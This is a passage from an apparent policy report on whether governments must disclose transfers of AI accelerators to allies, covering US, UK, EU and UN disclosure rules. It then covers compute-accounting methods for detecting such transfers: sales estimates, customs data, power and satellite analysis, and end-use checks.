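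- Project annexes and similar documents that mainly set out technical details for carrying out a published agreement.

The exemption for project annexes allows governments to publish an agreement without disclosing the quantity being transferred. For example, the United States and Australia could publish a general agreement on scientific computing and state in an unpublished annex that Australia will receive 1,250 servers. These exemptions do not remove the duty to report agreements to Congress, so the foreign affairs committees should still learn of a binding agreement that the public cannot read.

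A non-binding instrument, such as a memorandum of understanding, comes under the Act only if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. State Department regulations list factors for judging significance, including the instrument's importance to relations with another country, any new commitment or risk for the nation, and the interest of Congress or the public. A memorandum on 10,000 accelerators could well qualify, but the executive branch judges first whether it does.

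A written request works only if someone in Congress knows there is something to ask for. The Congressional Research Service cites an April 2025 request by the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for the text of US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary of State had already announced those arrangements, and after the request he included the diplomatic notes in the May report.

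The widest gap is that the definition leaves out any non-binding instrument made or carried out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. A committee cannot bring such an instrument under the Act by requesting it, though it can try to obtain the text through its other oversight powers. Oral arrangements may be another gap. The State Department must put binding oral agreements into writing so that it can report them, but the Act has no equally explicit requirement for non-binding ones.

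Searching the State Department's publications can therefore sometimes help establish whether an alleged agreement exists. The department publishes binding agreements in its *Treaties and Other International Acts Series* and non-binding texts in monthly files on a separate page. If someone alleges that an unclassified, civilian agreement entered into force a year ago, its absence from the series is evidence against the allegation, provided the department has published what it is required to. The absence of an alleged Pentagon memorandum is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

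### Arms sales and loans of government property

The Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to notify Congress before it completes large arms sales. Sales to NATO members and a few other close allies require notice only above a higher value, and Congress has less time to review them. The government normally publishes the unclassified notices, so the public can learn a lot about planned sales of aircraft or missiles.

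Accelerators usually fall outside this system because they are dual-use goods. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* section, the President designates defence articles on the US Munitions List, whereas the H100 is on the Commerce Department's separate list. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that House Republicans wanted "arms-sale style" oversight of chip exports, which suggests that arms-sale notices did not already cover the chips.

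The separation is incomplete, because goods under Commerce Department control can travel within an arms-sales programme. Licence exception GOV has a clause for items that the Defense Department sells, leases or lends under arms-sales law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this clause applies when a foreign government collects the items in the United States and takes them away on its own military aircraft or ships, or when the US military transport system carries them. If an ally bought a command system that included H100 servers, Congress might receive notice of the whole package, with the servers listed under a general heading such as computer equipment.

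A US agency also needs legal authority to transfer its own servers, and the authority it uses determines how much notice it must give. Equipment in the United States that an agency no longer needs normally goes first to other federal agencies, then to state bodies and eligible charities, and then to public sale. The head of the agency has more freedom to sell, lease or exchange surplus equipment located overseas, as long as the disposal is consistent with US foreign policy. Leasing a defence article to another country for a year or longer requires written notice to Congress, but ordinary servers usually fall outside both this requirement and the rules on arms sales.

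The Pentagon may be able to lend servers more simply under cross-servicing agreements, which can include the temporary use of nonlethal military equipment. It is debatable whether a rack of accelerators counts as military equipment, but if it does, an ally's forces could borrow it under an agreement that the Case-Zablocki Act exempts from publication.

An investigator should also check whether servers arriving in an ally's territory have been transferred to its government. GOV allows a US contractor to send government-furnished equipment abroad if no foreign person will receive it. The shipping documents must identify the US agency that owns the equipment, give a contact, and state that the property may not enter the trade of the country. H100 servers shipped to a base in Britain with these papers still belong to the United States and are for its use, so they have not been reallocated to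 the British government.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced on 30 April, would require BIS to notify Congress before it licenses certain AI chip exports. The bill covers any recipient that is located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others that are under a US arms embargo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI Overwatch Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* describes an earlier House version, which also covered the Maduro regime in Venezuela and allowed Congress to block a sale by joint resolution.

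Under the Senate text, BIS would send two committees a copy of the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving the licence, or 60 days for submissions between 10 July and 7 September. The documents would give the number of chips, the end user and the licence conditions, and certify that the sale would not harm US national security or help the recipient country's military. BIS would have to refuse licences for chips above a higher limit of 21,000 total processing performance. The H100 is below that limit, at about 16,000, so BIS could license it after giving notice.

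A transfer to an allied government would not by itself trigger this notice. The bill defines an "allied country", but its notice provisions do not use the term. A notice could still be required if the ally hired a data-centre company with a Chinese parent to receive the servers, because the test covers the recipient's ownership as well as its location. That notice would go to the committees first, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. A separate provision directs BIS to consider extending a licence exemption to some allied countries. The exemption would initially apply to approved US companies that keep ownership and control of their chips abroad. If BIS extended it to allies, some transfers that now need a licence might no longer need one, and BIS would have fewer applications on file.

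The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Act would be included in the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill. The White House later proposed additions on Chinese access to overseas data centres, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final bill, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it.

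Lau and colleagues describe the revised text as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, so anyone relying on the notice provisions should check the enacted wording. Both accounts describe a measure aimed at China and other countries of concern, and neither mentions a notice for transfers to allies.

### Treaties and memoranda between allies

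When the United States is not a party, the allies' own rules on treaties apply. In the United Kingdom, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament, with an explanatory memorandum, for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. This makes the text public. In exceptional cases a minister may ratify first, but must then lay the text and explain why. Treaties that enter into force on signature, without ratification, do not have to go through this procedure, though the government normally publishes them afterwards.

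A memorandum of understanding avoids the procedure because it is not legally binding, and British governments have no general duty to publish one. Whether a transfer must be made public therefore depends more on the form of the document than on its importance. In 2022 the UK used a memorandum for its asylum arrangement with Rwanda and published the text, but the House of Lords International Agreements Committee objected that using a memorandum had denied Parliament the scrutiny a treaty would receive. If Britain and Japan recorded the reallocation of 1,250 servers in a memorandum, no treaty rule would require it to be shown to Parliament or the public.

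The United Nations Charter has a broader rule, but again only for binding agreements. Article 102 requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. The penalty for not registering is that the parties cannot rely on the agreement before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. Two allies that don't intend to sue each other over a transfer would lose little by leaving a binding agreement unregistered, though they would still breach the Charter.

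### Procurement notices in the European Union

EU procurement law is a better source of public information about chips, because it applies to purchases. Under Directive 2014/24/EU, a central government body that buys goods worth more than about €140,000 normally has to publish a call for bids in the EU's online tender database, followed by an award notice within 30 days of concluding the contract. A notice may show that a ministry ordered 5,000 servers, who supplied them and at what price, although the buyer can leave out details whose release would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests.

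The duty to advertise does not automatically apply to later transfers of the servers. If a German ministry gives 1,250 of them to a French supercomputing centre, the centre has no purchase contract to advertise. If it pays for them, the deal may count as a public contract. However, the directive exempts some cooperation between public authorities that pursue shared public tasks and carry out less than a fifth of the activities concerned on the open market.

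Redirected orders can make procurement notices misleading. Suppose the German ministry remains the buyer and asks the supplier to deliver part of its order to France. Changing the delivery address alone may not require a new notice, so the public record would still list all 5,000 servers as a German purchase. If the French centre signs its own contract with the supplier, it may have to publish a notice, which an investigator could compare with the German one.

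Defence purchases have wider exemptions. Directive 2009/81/EC, which governs defence procurement, excludes contracts between governments for military or sensitive equipment. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The EU's Court of Justice reads that article narrowly and expects the state to justify using it. A research ministry would have difficulty relying on it, but a defence ministry might not.

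### Budgets and gifts of public property

Parliaments rarely learn from a budget vote where equipment will later go. A legislature may see only a total when it approves money for a national computing programme. In Germany, the parliament's budget committee has long reviewed individual defence purchases above €25 million, and a small confidential committee handles the intelligence services' budgets. These reviews cover the purchase, so an ally's later use of the servers may never come up.

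The rules on giving away public property can require more disclosure. Under the British Treasury's guidance, *Managing Public Money*, a department that plans a gift worth more than £300,000 should notify the House of Commons in a public minute and normally wait 14 sitting days before making it. A gift of 1,250 H100 servers would far exceed that threshold. If Britain sold the same servers to Japan at market value, it would not need a minute. It is less clear whether free computing time counts as a gift, and a department could reasonably describe it as part of a joint research project.

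Germany's Federal Budget Code allows a ministry to dispose of assets, or let someone else use them, only if it will not need them in the foreseeable future, and normally only at full value. The budget can authorise exceptions, which would usually be public, but the finance ministry can also grant one for an urgent federal interest without going to parliament. France's constitution requires parliamentary approval for treaties that commit the state's finances, but a non-binding memorandum is not a treaty.

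### Legal opportunity and evidence of use

The gaps in these laws mean that an unannounced transfer can be lawful, but they are weak evidence that one has occurred. The Congressional Research Service cites legal scholars whose empirical research suggests that the defence and intelligence exclusion may keep a considerable number of non-binding instruments outside the Case-Zablocki Act. This makes it plausible that allies have many kinds of unpublished defence arrangements, but it does not identify any that reallocate accelerators. The licensing information released by the House committee concerned China, so it does not identify any either.

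Someone who claims that A secretly gave B 10,000 accelerators needs evidence of that particular transfer, such as a document, a witness or a change in the number of servers. If they claim that the secrecy was illegal, they also need to identify a specific disclosure duty that applied to A or B and show that no exemption lifted it.

The table compares the duties for the four routes. It assumes that B is an allied government in a licence-free destination and will use the accelerators itself, unless a row states otherwise. "Confidential" means that an agency or legislature receives notice, but the public does not normally see it.

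| Duty | Shipment | Change of holder in place | Redirected order | Shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export licence, if BIS requires one | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | None |
| US electronic export filing | Confidential if the chips leave from the US | None | Confidential if the chips leave from the US | None |
| 2025 licence report to Congress | None | None | None | None |
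| Case-Zablocki Act, binding agreement with the US | Public, or confidential if exempt | Public, or confidential if exempt | Public, or confidential if exempt | Public, or confidential if exempt |
| Case-Zablocki Act, non-binding Pentagon or intelligence instrument | None | None | None | None |
| US arms-sale notice | None, unless part of an arms package | None, unless part of an arms package | None, unless part of an arms package | None |
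| AI OVERWATCH Act, if enacted | None | None | None | None |
| UK treaty-laying, treaty that needs ratification | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| UN registration, binding agreement | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Non-binding memorandum between allies other than the US | None | None | None | None |
| EU procurement notice, if B is an EU body and pays | Public, or none if exempt | Public, or none if exempt | Public if B signs its own contract, or none if exempt | Public, or none if exempt |
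| Ordinary budget vote on A's purchase | None for the transfer | None for the transfer | None for the transfer | None for the transfer |
| UK minute for a gift above £300,000 | Public | Public | Public if the UK pays | Unclear |

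## Counting the chips a country holds

Even if nobody has to announce a transfer, it may leave a country with fewer accelerators than its records imply. Looking for that shortfall requires compute accounting, which means estimating how many accelerators each holder has from records of sales, trade, retirement, power use and buildings. The central calculation is a balance over some period, usually a year:

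closing stock = opening stock + imports and domestic deliveries − exports − retirements

The balance gives the number of chips A should have at the end of the year. A reallocation can appear as a recorded export in the balance, or as a difference between that number and a separate count, based for example on an inspection or on the electricity that A's data centres use.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Models can increasingly be trained across several data centres, so hidden chips need not be in one conspicuous building, whereas the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. (They use "compute accounting" to mean a data centre's record of what its chips have been doing.) Their approach assumes that governments establish where the chips are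 at some starting date and keep watching them. An outsider studying two allies rarely knows where the chips were at the start and has to estimate it.

The analyst must also decide whose chips to count. Most published figures are for a country or a company, and a government may hold only a small part of the chips on its territory. In a balance for the government alone, servers bought from a domestic cloud company count as deliveries and servers sold to one count as exports, though nothing crosses a border. For simplicity, the table shows an invented year in which A's government owns every accelerator in the country.

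| Term | H100-class chips | Standard deviation of the estimate | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 28,000 | 3,000 | Earlier counts, procurement notices, supercomputer lists |
| Imports and domestic deliveries | +14,000 | 2,500 | Makers' sales, customs statistics |
| Exports | 0 | None assumed | Customs statistics, export permits |
| Retirements | −2,000 | 800 | Age of the chips, disposal records |
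| Closing stock | 40,000 | 4,000 | |

The standard deviation is a measure of the typical error. If errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation. Independent errors partly offset each other, so the analyst adds their squares and takes the square root:

√(3,000² + 2,500² + 800²) ≈ 4,000

The opening stock contributes the most to the error in the closing stock, because it carries forward the mistakes of earlier years. If inspectors had counted every server on 1 January, that error would fall to about 2,600.

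Retired chips are easy to overlook. The research organisation Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for them in its *AI Chip Sales* database, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the world's stock. That may not be true of a single government's stock, which might consist of one large machine bought four years ago. Epoch puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. A country that bought 4,000 chips a year for six years would still have all 24,000 if they lasted six years, but only 12,000 if they lasted three. A could also record 1,250 servers as retired but send them to B. A's total would then be correct, but the balance would wrongly attribute the fall to retirements.

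### Makers' sales

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter but rarely discloses how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. According to the *Methodology* for its sales data, Epoch uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split the company's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, then divides each model's share by an average price. For 2024, it assumes that Nvidia received between $25,000 and $32,000 for each H100 or H200, so $1 billion in revenue from these models would mean about 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

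Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare test of this method when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell is the next one. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 7.5 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15 per cent too low. The total is only about 2 per cent too low, perhaps because Epoch credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The Hopper result is a weaker test than it seems, because Epoch had adjusted some price assumptions partly in response to Huang's disclosure.

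The test also shows how units can distort a count. Huang actually spoke of 6 million Blackwells, because he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each chip. Anyone who took the figure literally would have counted each chip twice. Another common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak 8-bit performance as a multiple of the H100's. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision that raised the estimated computing power of Google's own accelerators by 36 per cent but the estimated number of chips by only about 5 per cent. A balance in H100-equivalents can therefore change considerably when hardly any chips have been added, so an analyst looking for missing servers should count chips of each model separately.

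For individual chip models and quarters, most of Epoch's 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the middle estimate. Its figures cover delivered chips, some of which may not yet be installed. This affects comparisons of sales with electricity use, because a chip delivered in December may draw no power until spring.

World sales figures are also of little use for estimating the stock of a country of A's size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's total capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. An error of just one per cent in that total would be about 150,000, almost four times A's whole stock, so an analyst cannot find A's share by subtracting everyone else's.

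Company filings can mislead about location as well. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, because it classified sales by where it sent the bill. The same report put shipments to Singapore at less than 2 per cent of revenue. Epoch AI also tracks chip ownership, but mainly by company. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies have data centres in many countries, so their purchases do not show how many chips any one country holds.

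### A worked count for China

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates China's total compute in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It adds up purchases and remote access, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing power | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
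| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The count of legal purchases is the most precise, partly because Nvidia designed models such as the H20 for the Chinese market to satisfy American export rules. Almost all H20 sales were therefore to China. No chipmaker produces a special model for A, so a similar count for an ally would have to start from less informative sales figures.

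The estimate for smuggling is much less stable. ChinaTalk raised its middle estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling should matter less for a close ally, which can buy chips openly. But remote access would matter just as much, and ChinaTalk calls it the most uncertain part of the count.

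A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be partly luck because the ranges are so wide. ChinaTalk claims only to be within an order of magnitude. The total also isn't adjusted for chips that have burnt out.

### Supercomputer lists and cluster databases

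A government that wants recognition for its science may publish data that an analyst can use to count its chips. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year and gives the number of processor cores in each machine's accelerators. The list counts 132 cores for each H100 in a standard server, so the 1,900,800 accelerator cores in Microsoft's Eagle system correspond to 14,400 chips. If A had submitted its largest machine, an analyst could calculate part of the opening stock in the same way.

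The list is far from complete, because owners decide whether to submit a machine and must run a demanding test on it. The test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for simulations but not for most AI work. A science ministry has reasons to take part that a defence ministry or cloud company may not. Public machines are also a shrinking share of the total. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity grew from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

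Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* combined such lists with news articles, press releases and technical papers. It has more than 500 entries, but as of March 2025 they covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, and Epoch no longer maintains the dataset. Epoch AI concluded from the same data that the United States had about three-quarters of global cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. A dataset with so many gaps can be used to rank countries roughly, but not to show that France, for example, has lost 10,000 chips, because a cluster missing from the data might never have been recorded.

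Entries also go out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. An analyst who uses last year's list as the opening stock must add everything A has installed since then, or a normal purchase may look like a transfer from an ally.

### Customs statistics

Customs offices classify goods with an international system of codes. Countries share the first six digits and add their own after that. AI hardware can fall under 8471.50 (processing units), 8471.80 (other computer units) or 8473.30 (computer parts), and none of these codes is specific to accelerators.

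American rulings from spring 2026 show how broad the tariff categories are. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) assigns Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of the most advanced accelerators, to code 8471.50.0150. The agency's *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) assigns the same code to a Dell database server, and its *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) assigns it to gaming PCs.

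Quantities are no easier to interpret than values. The rack's maker imports 18 trays, each with four accelerators, from Taiwan into Mexico and assembles them there for the American market. Both the trays and the finished rack fall under customs code 8471.50, so the same 72 chips could appear as 18 units entering Mexico and one unit leaving it. An analyst who added the two flows would count the chips twice.

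Governments can create narrower categories if they want to. In 2026 the United States introduced an extra 25 per cent tariff on some chips and the equipment that contains them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection defines the chips by their total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. The definition, which Gomsa (2026) reproduces, covers two narrow bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
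- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The H200 fits the first band. The H100's TPP of about 16,000 is also within the band's limits, but its memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second is too low, so A's servers would stay in the general category. In any case, the tariff applies only to imports into the United States, so it would not help with a shipment from A to B.

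With only a broad category, the analyst has to estimate the number of chips from their declared value. H100 servers cost about $35,000 per chip in Epoch's collection of public price listings, so B's 10,000 chips would be worth $350 million. At the $190,000 per eight-chip server that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated for large cloud companies in 2025, they would be worth about $238 million. Used servers might have an even lower declared value.

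Whether such a sum stands out depends on how much computer equipment the two countries normally trade. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. B's servers would be less than a fifth of that month's exports, but they would stand out between two countries that normally trade $10 million of servers a month.

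Trade figures for a broad category can also be reported as figures for chips, as happened with the Malaysian data. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relayed a social media post that treated Taiwanese trade data as imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes Nvidia's accelerators. TrendForce also gave a March figure of $2.40 billion for computer systems, 28 per cent more than Tom's Hardware gave. Neither figure includes a count of the accelerators in the shipments.

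#### Comparing exports with imports

Servers missing from one country's export records may still appear in its partner's import statistics. Comparing the two can expose a missing shipment, but they rarely match even when everyone reports honestly. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports, and two customs offices may choose different codes for the same server.

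A more serious problem for AI servers is that import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they are going. If country A sends Taiwanese-made servers to country B, A's statistics may show an export to B while B's show an import from Taiwan. US customs decided that even the rack assembled in Mexico originates in Taiwan, because its Taiwanese trays do the essential work. Some countries also publish the country that goods were dispatched from, which is better for comparing one country's exports with another's imports.

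American export records would not fill the gap. Individual filings are confidential, so the public sees only monthly totals for each product code and destination. The filings also omit servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Japan, even though US export rules apply to them, so Taiwan's export records and Japan's import records are better sources for those shipments. Within the European Union, analysts depend on surveys of trade between member states.

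Some declarations are false. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reported that Malaysian customs officers had found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in a shipment declared as ordinary computer components. Allied governments making a lawful transfer have less reason to lie than a smuggler, but a clerk could list the servers as "parts" by mistake, which would distort the statistics in the same way.

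### Electricity, cooling and buildings

Power use gives a check that does not depend on trade records. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. If the data centre uses another 20 per cent for cooling and electrical losses, the 1,250 servers in the example need

1,250 × 10.2 kW × 1.2 ≈ 15.3 MW

and all 5,000 need about 61 MW. Epoch's rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips gives a similar result. The 10,000 chips are rated at 700 watts each, or 7 MW together, so the data centre would draw about 14 MW.

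The calculation is less reliable in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes a facility overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. It adds 14 per cent for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Servers also draw less than their maximum power when they have less work to do. The table shows what a reading of 15.3 MW could mean under four sets of assumptions.

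| Assumption | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers at full power, overhead 1.2 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| The same, with 14 per cent for other equipment and overhead 1.4 | 940 | 7,500 |
| H100 servers at 60 per cent of full power, overhead 1.2 | 2,080 | 16,700 |
| Newer B200 servers (14.3 kW) at full power, overhead 1.2 | 890 | 7,100 |

A B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so the last row has the fewest chips but the most computing power, almost 18,000 H100-equivalents. Real sites differ by a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese data centre with 170 MW for computing equipment holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 for 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. Both estimates depend on which chips Epoch thinks are inside, so they show how much the choice of chip matters but don't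 test the method's accuracy.

Outsiders often can't get electricity readings and may have to infer power from satellite pictures. Epoch's researchers recognise an AI data centre by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. They then count the cooling units, measure the fans and use data on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so subtracting other heat sources from this figure gives the power available to the computers. Permits and company documents provide further checks, especially air-quality permits, which may list every diesel generator.

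At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The flow of cooling water given in a permit implied almost exactly the same number. Epoch's estimate was equally close in the one other case where it knew the cooling capacity. Where it could compare the model only with another estimate, its results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its estimates of computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Based on product specifications alone, its estimates of cooling capacity could be off by as much as a factor of two.

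These are the best published tests of the method, but Epoch tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment can cause such errors. Epoch first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even with six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for others to check the work.

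The main difficulty with A and B is that their stocks are small. On 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent, and Epoch acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW. A's entire stock needs only 61 MW, and if its servers are spread across several university buildings, nobody may have looked for them. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

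Cooling equipment visible in satellite images shows how many servers a building could support, which may differ from how many it contains. If country A moves 1,250 servers to country B, the chillers stay on the roof in A and the images do not change. A new building in B is easier to see, but B might put the servers in an existing hall.

### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosure law

Malaysia has begun to collect some of these figures officially, because the United States suspects that traders use the country to send chips to China. Its trade ministry requires permits to move US-origin high-performance AI chips out of or through the country. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, identifies the rule's legal basis as the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers exports, transhipment, transit and brokering. Reuters'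 *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) dates the start of the rule to 2025, while The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* gives July 2026.

The permits give the Malaysian government a record of chip exports, but little information about how many chips enter the country and stay there. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law to collect that information. Companies that want to build data centres would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they bring in, Reuters reported. The Straits Times reported that data centres would also have to disclose their electricity consumption, and that the government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027.

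Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that the real power draw of AI chips varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. The first objection is right if electricity use is the only evidence. Suppose a site declares 1,250 H100 servers and draws 9.2 MW. It could be running all of them at 60 per cent of full power, or have sent 500 abroad and be running the other 750 at full power.

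An analyst can check the electricity figure against the declared number of imports. A site that has declared 1,250 servers but draws only 1 MW for months is not using most of them, which would justify a visit. But the electricity bill covers the whole site, while the disclosure duty will cover only GPUs under US export controls, so an operator could send controlled chips away and replace them with other equipment that uses the same amount of power. Only an inspection or other evidence about the hardware would reveal the change.

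The planned law may not reveal who uses the chips either. The trade ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times, said operators who rent out space and power for other companies' servers may have limited knowledge of the ultimate users. A Malaysian ministry could therefore report its imports and electricity use correctly without disclosing that it had let an ally use its chips.

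### How large a loss would show

With a standard deviation of 4,000 chips, or 10 per cent of A's stock, a loss of 10,000 chips is 2.5 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate would be too high by that much or more in only about one count in 160. A loss of 3,000 is 0.75 standard deviations, and an estimate would be too high by at least that much in almost one count in four. A shortfall of 10,000 would therefore justify an investigation, but one of 3,000 could easily be an error in the estimate.

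This assumes that the analyst knows exactly how many chips A has now. If the second count also has an independent error of 4,000, the standard deviation of the difference is about 5,700, and the loss of 10,000 falls to 1.8 standard deviations. Using the same method for both counts can help, because the error from a wrong price or overhead affects both and partly cancels out. This only works if the mix of chips and the way A runs them have not changed much.

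An error of 10 per cent is also optimistic for an outsider with public data. If errors are proportional and roughly normal, Epoch's usual interval for sales corresponds to a standard deviation of about 25 per cent, and the estimated accuracy of its power figures implies about the same. For A's 40,000 chips, that standard deviation is 10,000 chips, as large as the loss. An ally that can read A's purchase contracts could get the error well below 10 per cent.

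The transfer may be easier to detect in B's stock, because 10,000 chips are a larger share of a smaller stock. Suppose B had 8,000 chips and now has 18,000. With errors of 10 per cent in both counts, the increase is about five standard deviations. This would give the analyst a specific shipment to look for, but it would not prove that the chips came from A, since B could have bought them.

How much of this applies depends on the route that A and B chose:

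- **Shipment.** A's stock falls by 10,000 and B's rises by the same number. A customs record may exist on both sides, and about 15 MW of demand moves from one country to the other if the servers run at full power in both.
- **Redirected order.** A balance that uses actual deliveries is correct for A and contains no unexplained loss, so the analyst has to compare it with A's published order. The servers appear in B as an import from wherever the supplier assembled them, and trade between A and B shows nothing.
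- **Change of holder in place.** A balance for the country does not change, and neither do the customs figures or the buildings. A balance for A's government falls by 10,000 if the analyst has ownership or user records. Electricity use changes only if B works the chips harder or less hard than A did.
- **Shared access.** Every term in the balance stays the same. If B uses chips that were idle, A's electricity use may even rise.

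When access to chips is shared, the analyst needs to count use separately from ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates leading AI developers' computing power separately from the chips they own, but it does not do this for governments.

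## Checking end users and inspecting sites

Compute accounting can suggest that A has fewer servers than it should, but confirming the loss usually takes a visit to the data centre. US officials already visit foreign buyers of controlled goods to carry out end-use checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chooses these visits mainly to catch diversion to adversaries, so they would seldom reveal that one ally had passed servers to another. An inspection designed to detect such transfers could find a large loss by checking about a dozen servers, but A would have to agree to it.

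### How BIS carries out an end-use check

Export compliance specialists at BIS choose cases to check, which can include shipments that needed no licence, and submit them for approval. They search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. BIS issues priorities every year, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) found that most of the specialists did not know about the main document setting them out or did not use it. The specialists sifted through millions of records largely by hand. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

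Before the goods leave, an official carries out a pre-licence check by visiting the prospective buyer to find out whether it is a genuine organisation that could plausibly use the goods. If the order is for 1,250 H100 servers, the official might ask to see a hall with about 15 MW of power and cooling.

In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer after delivery, asks to see the goods, and checks that the buyer still has them and is using them as intended. Before the visit, a specialist tries to get the licence, invoice and transport papers from the exporter so that the official knows what should be there. Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates make most of the visits, and special agents travel from the United States to countries that no officer covers.

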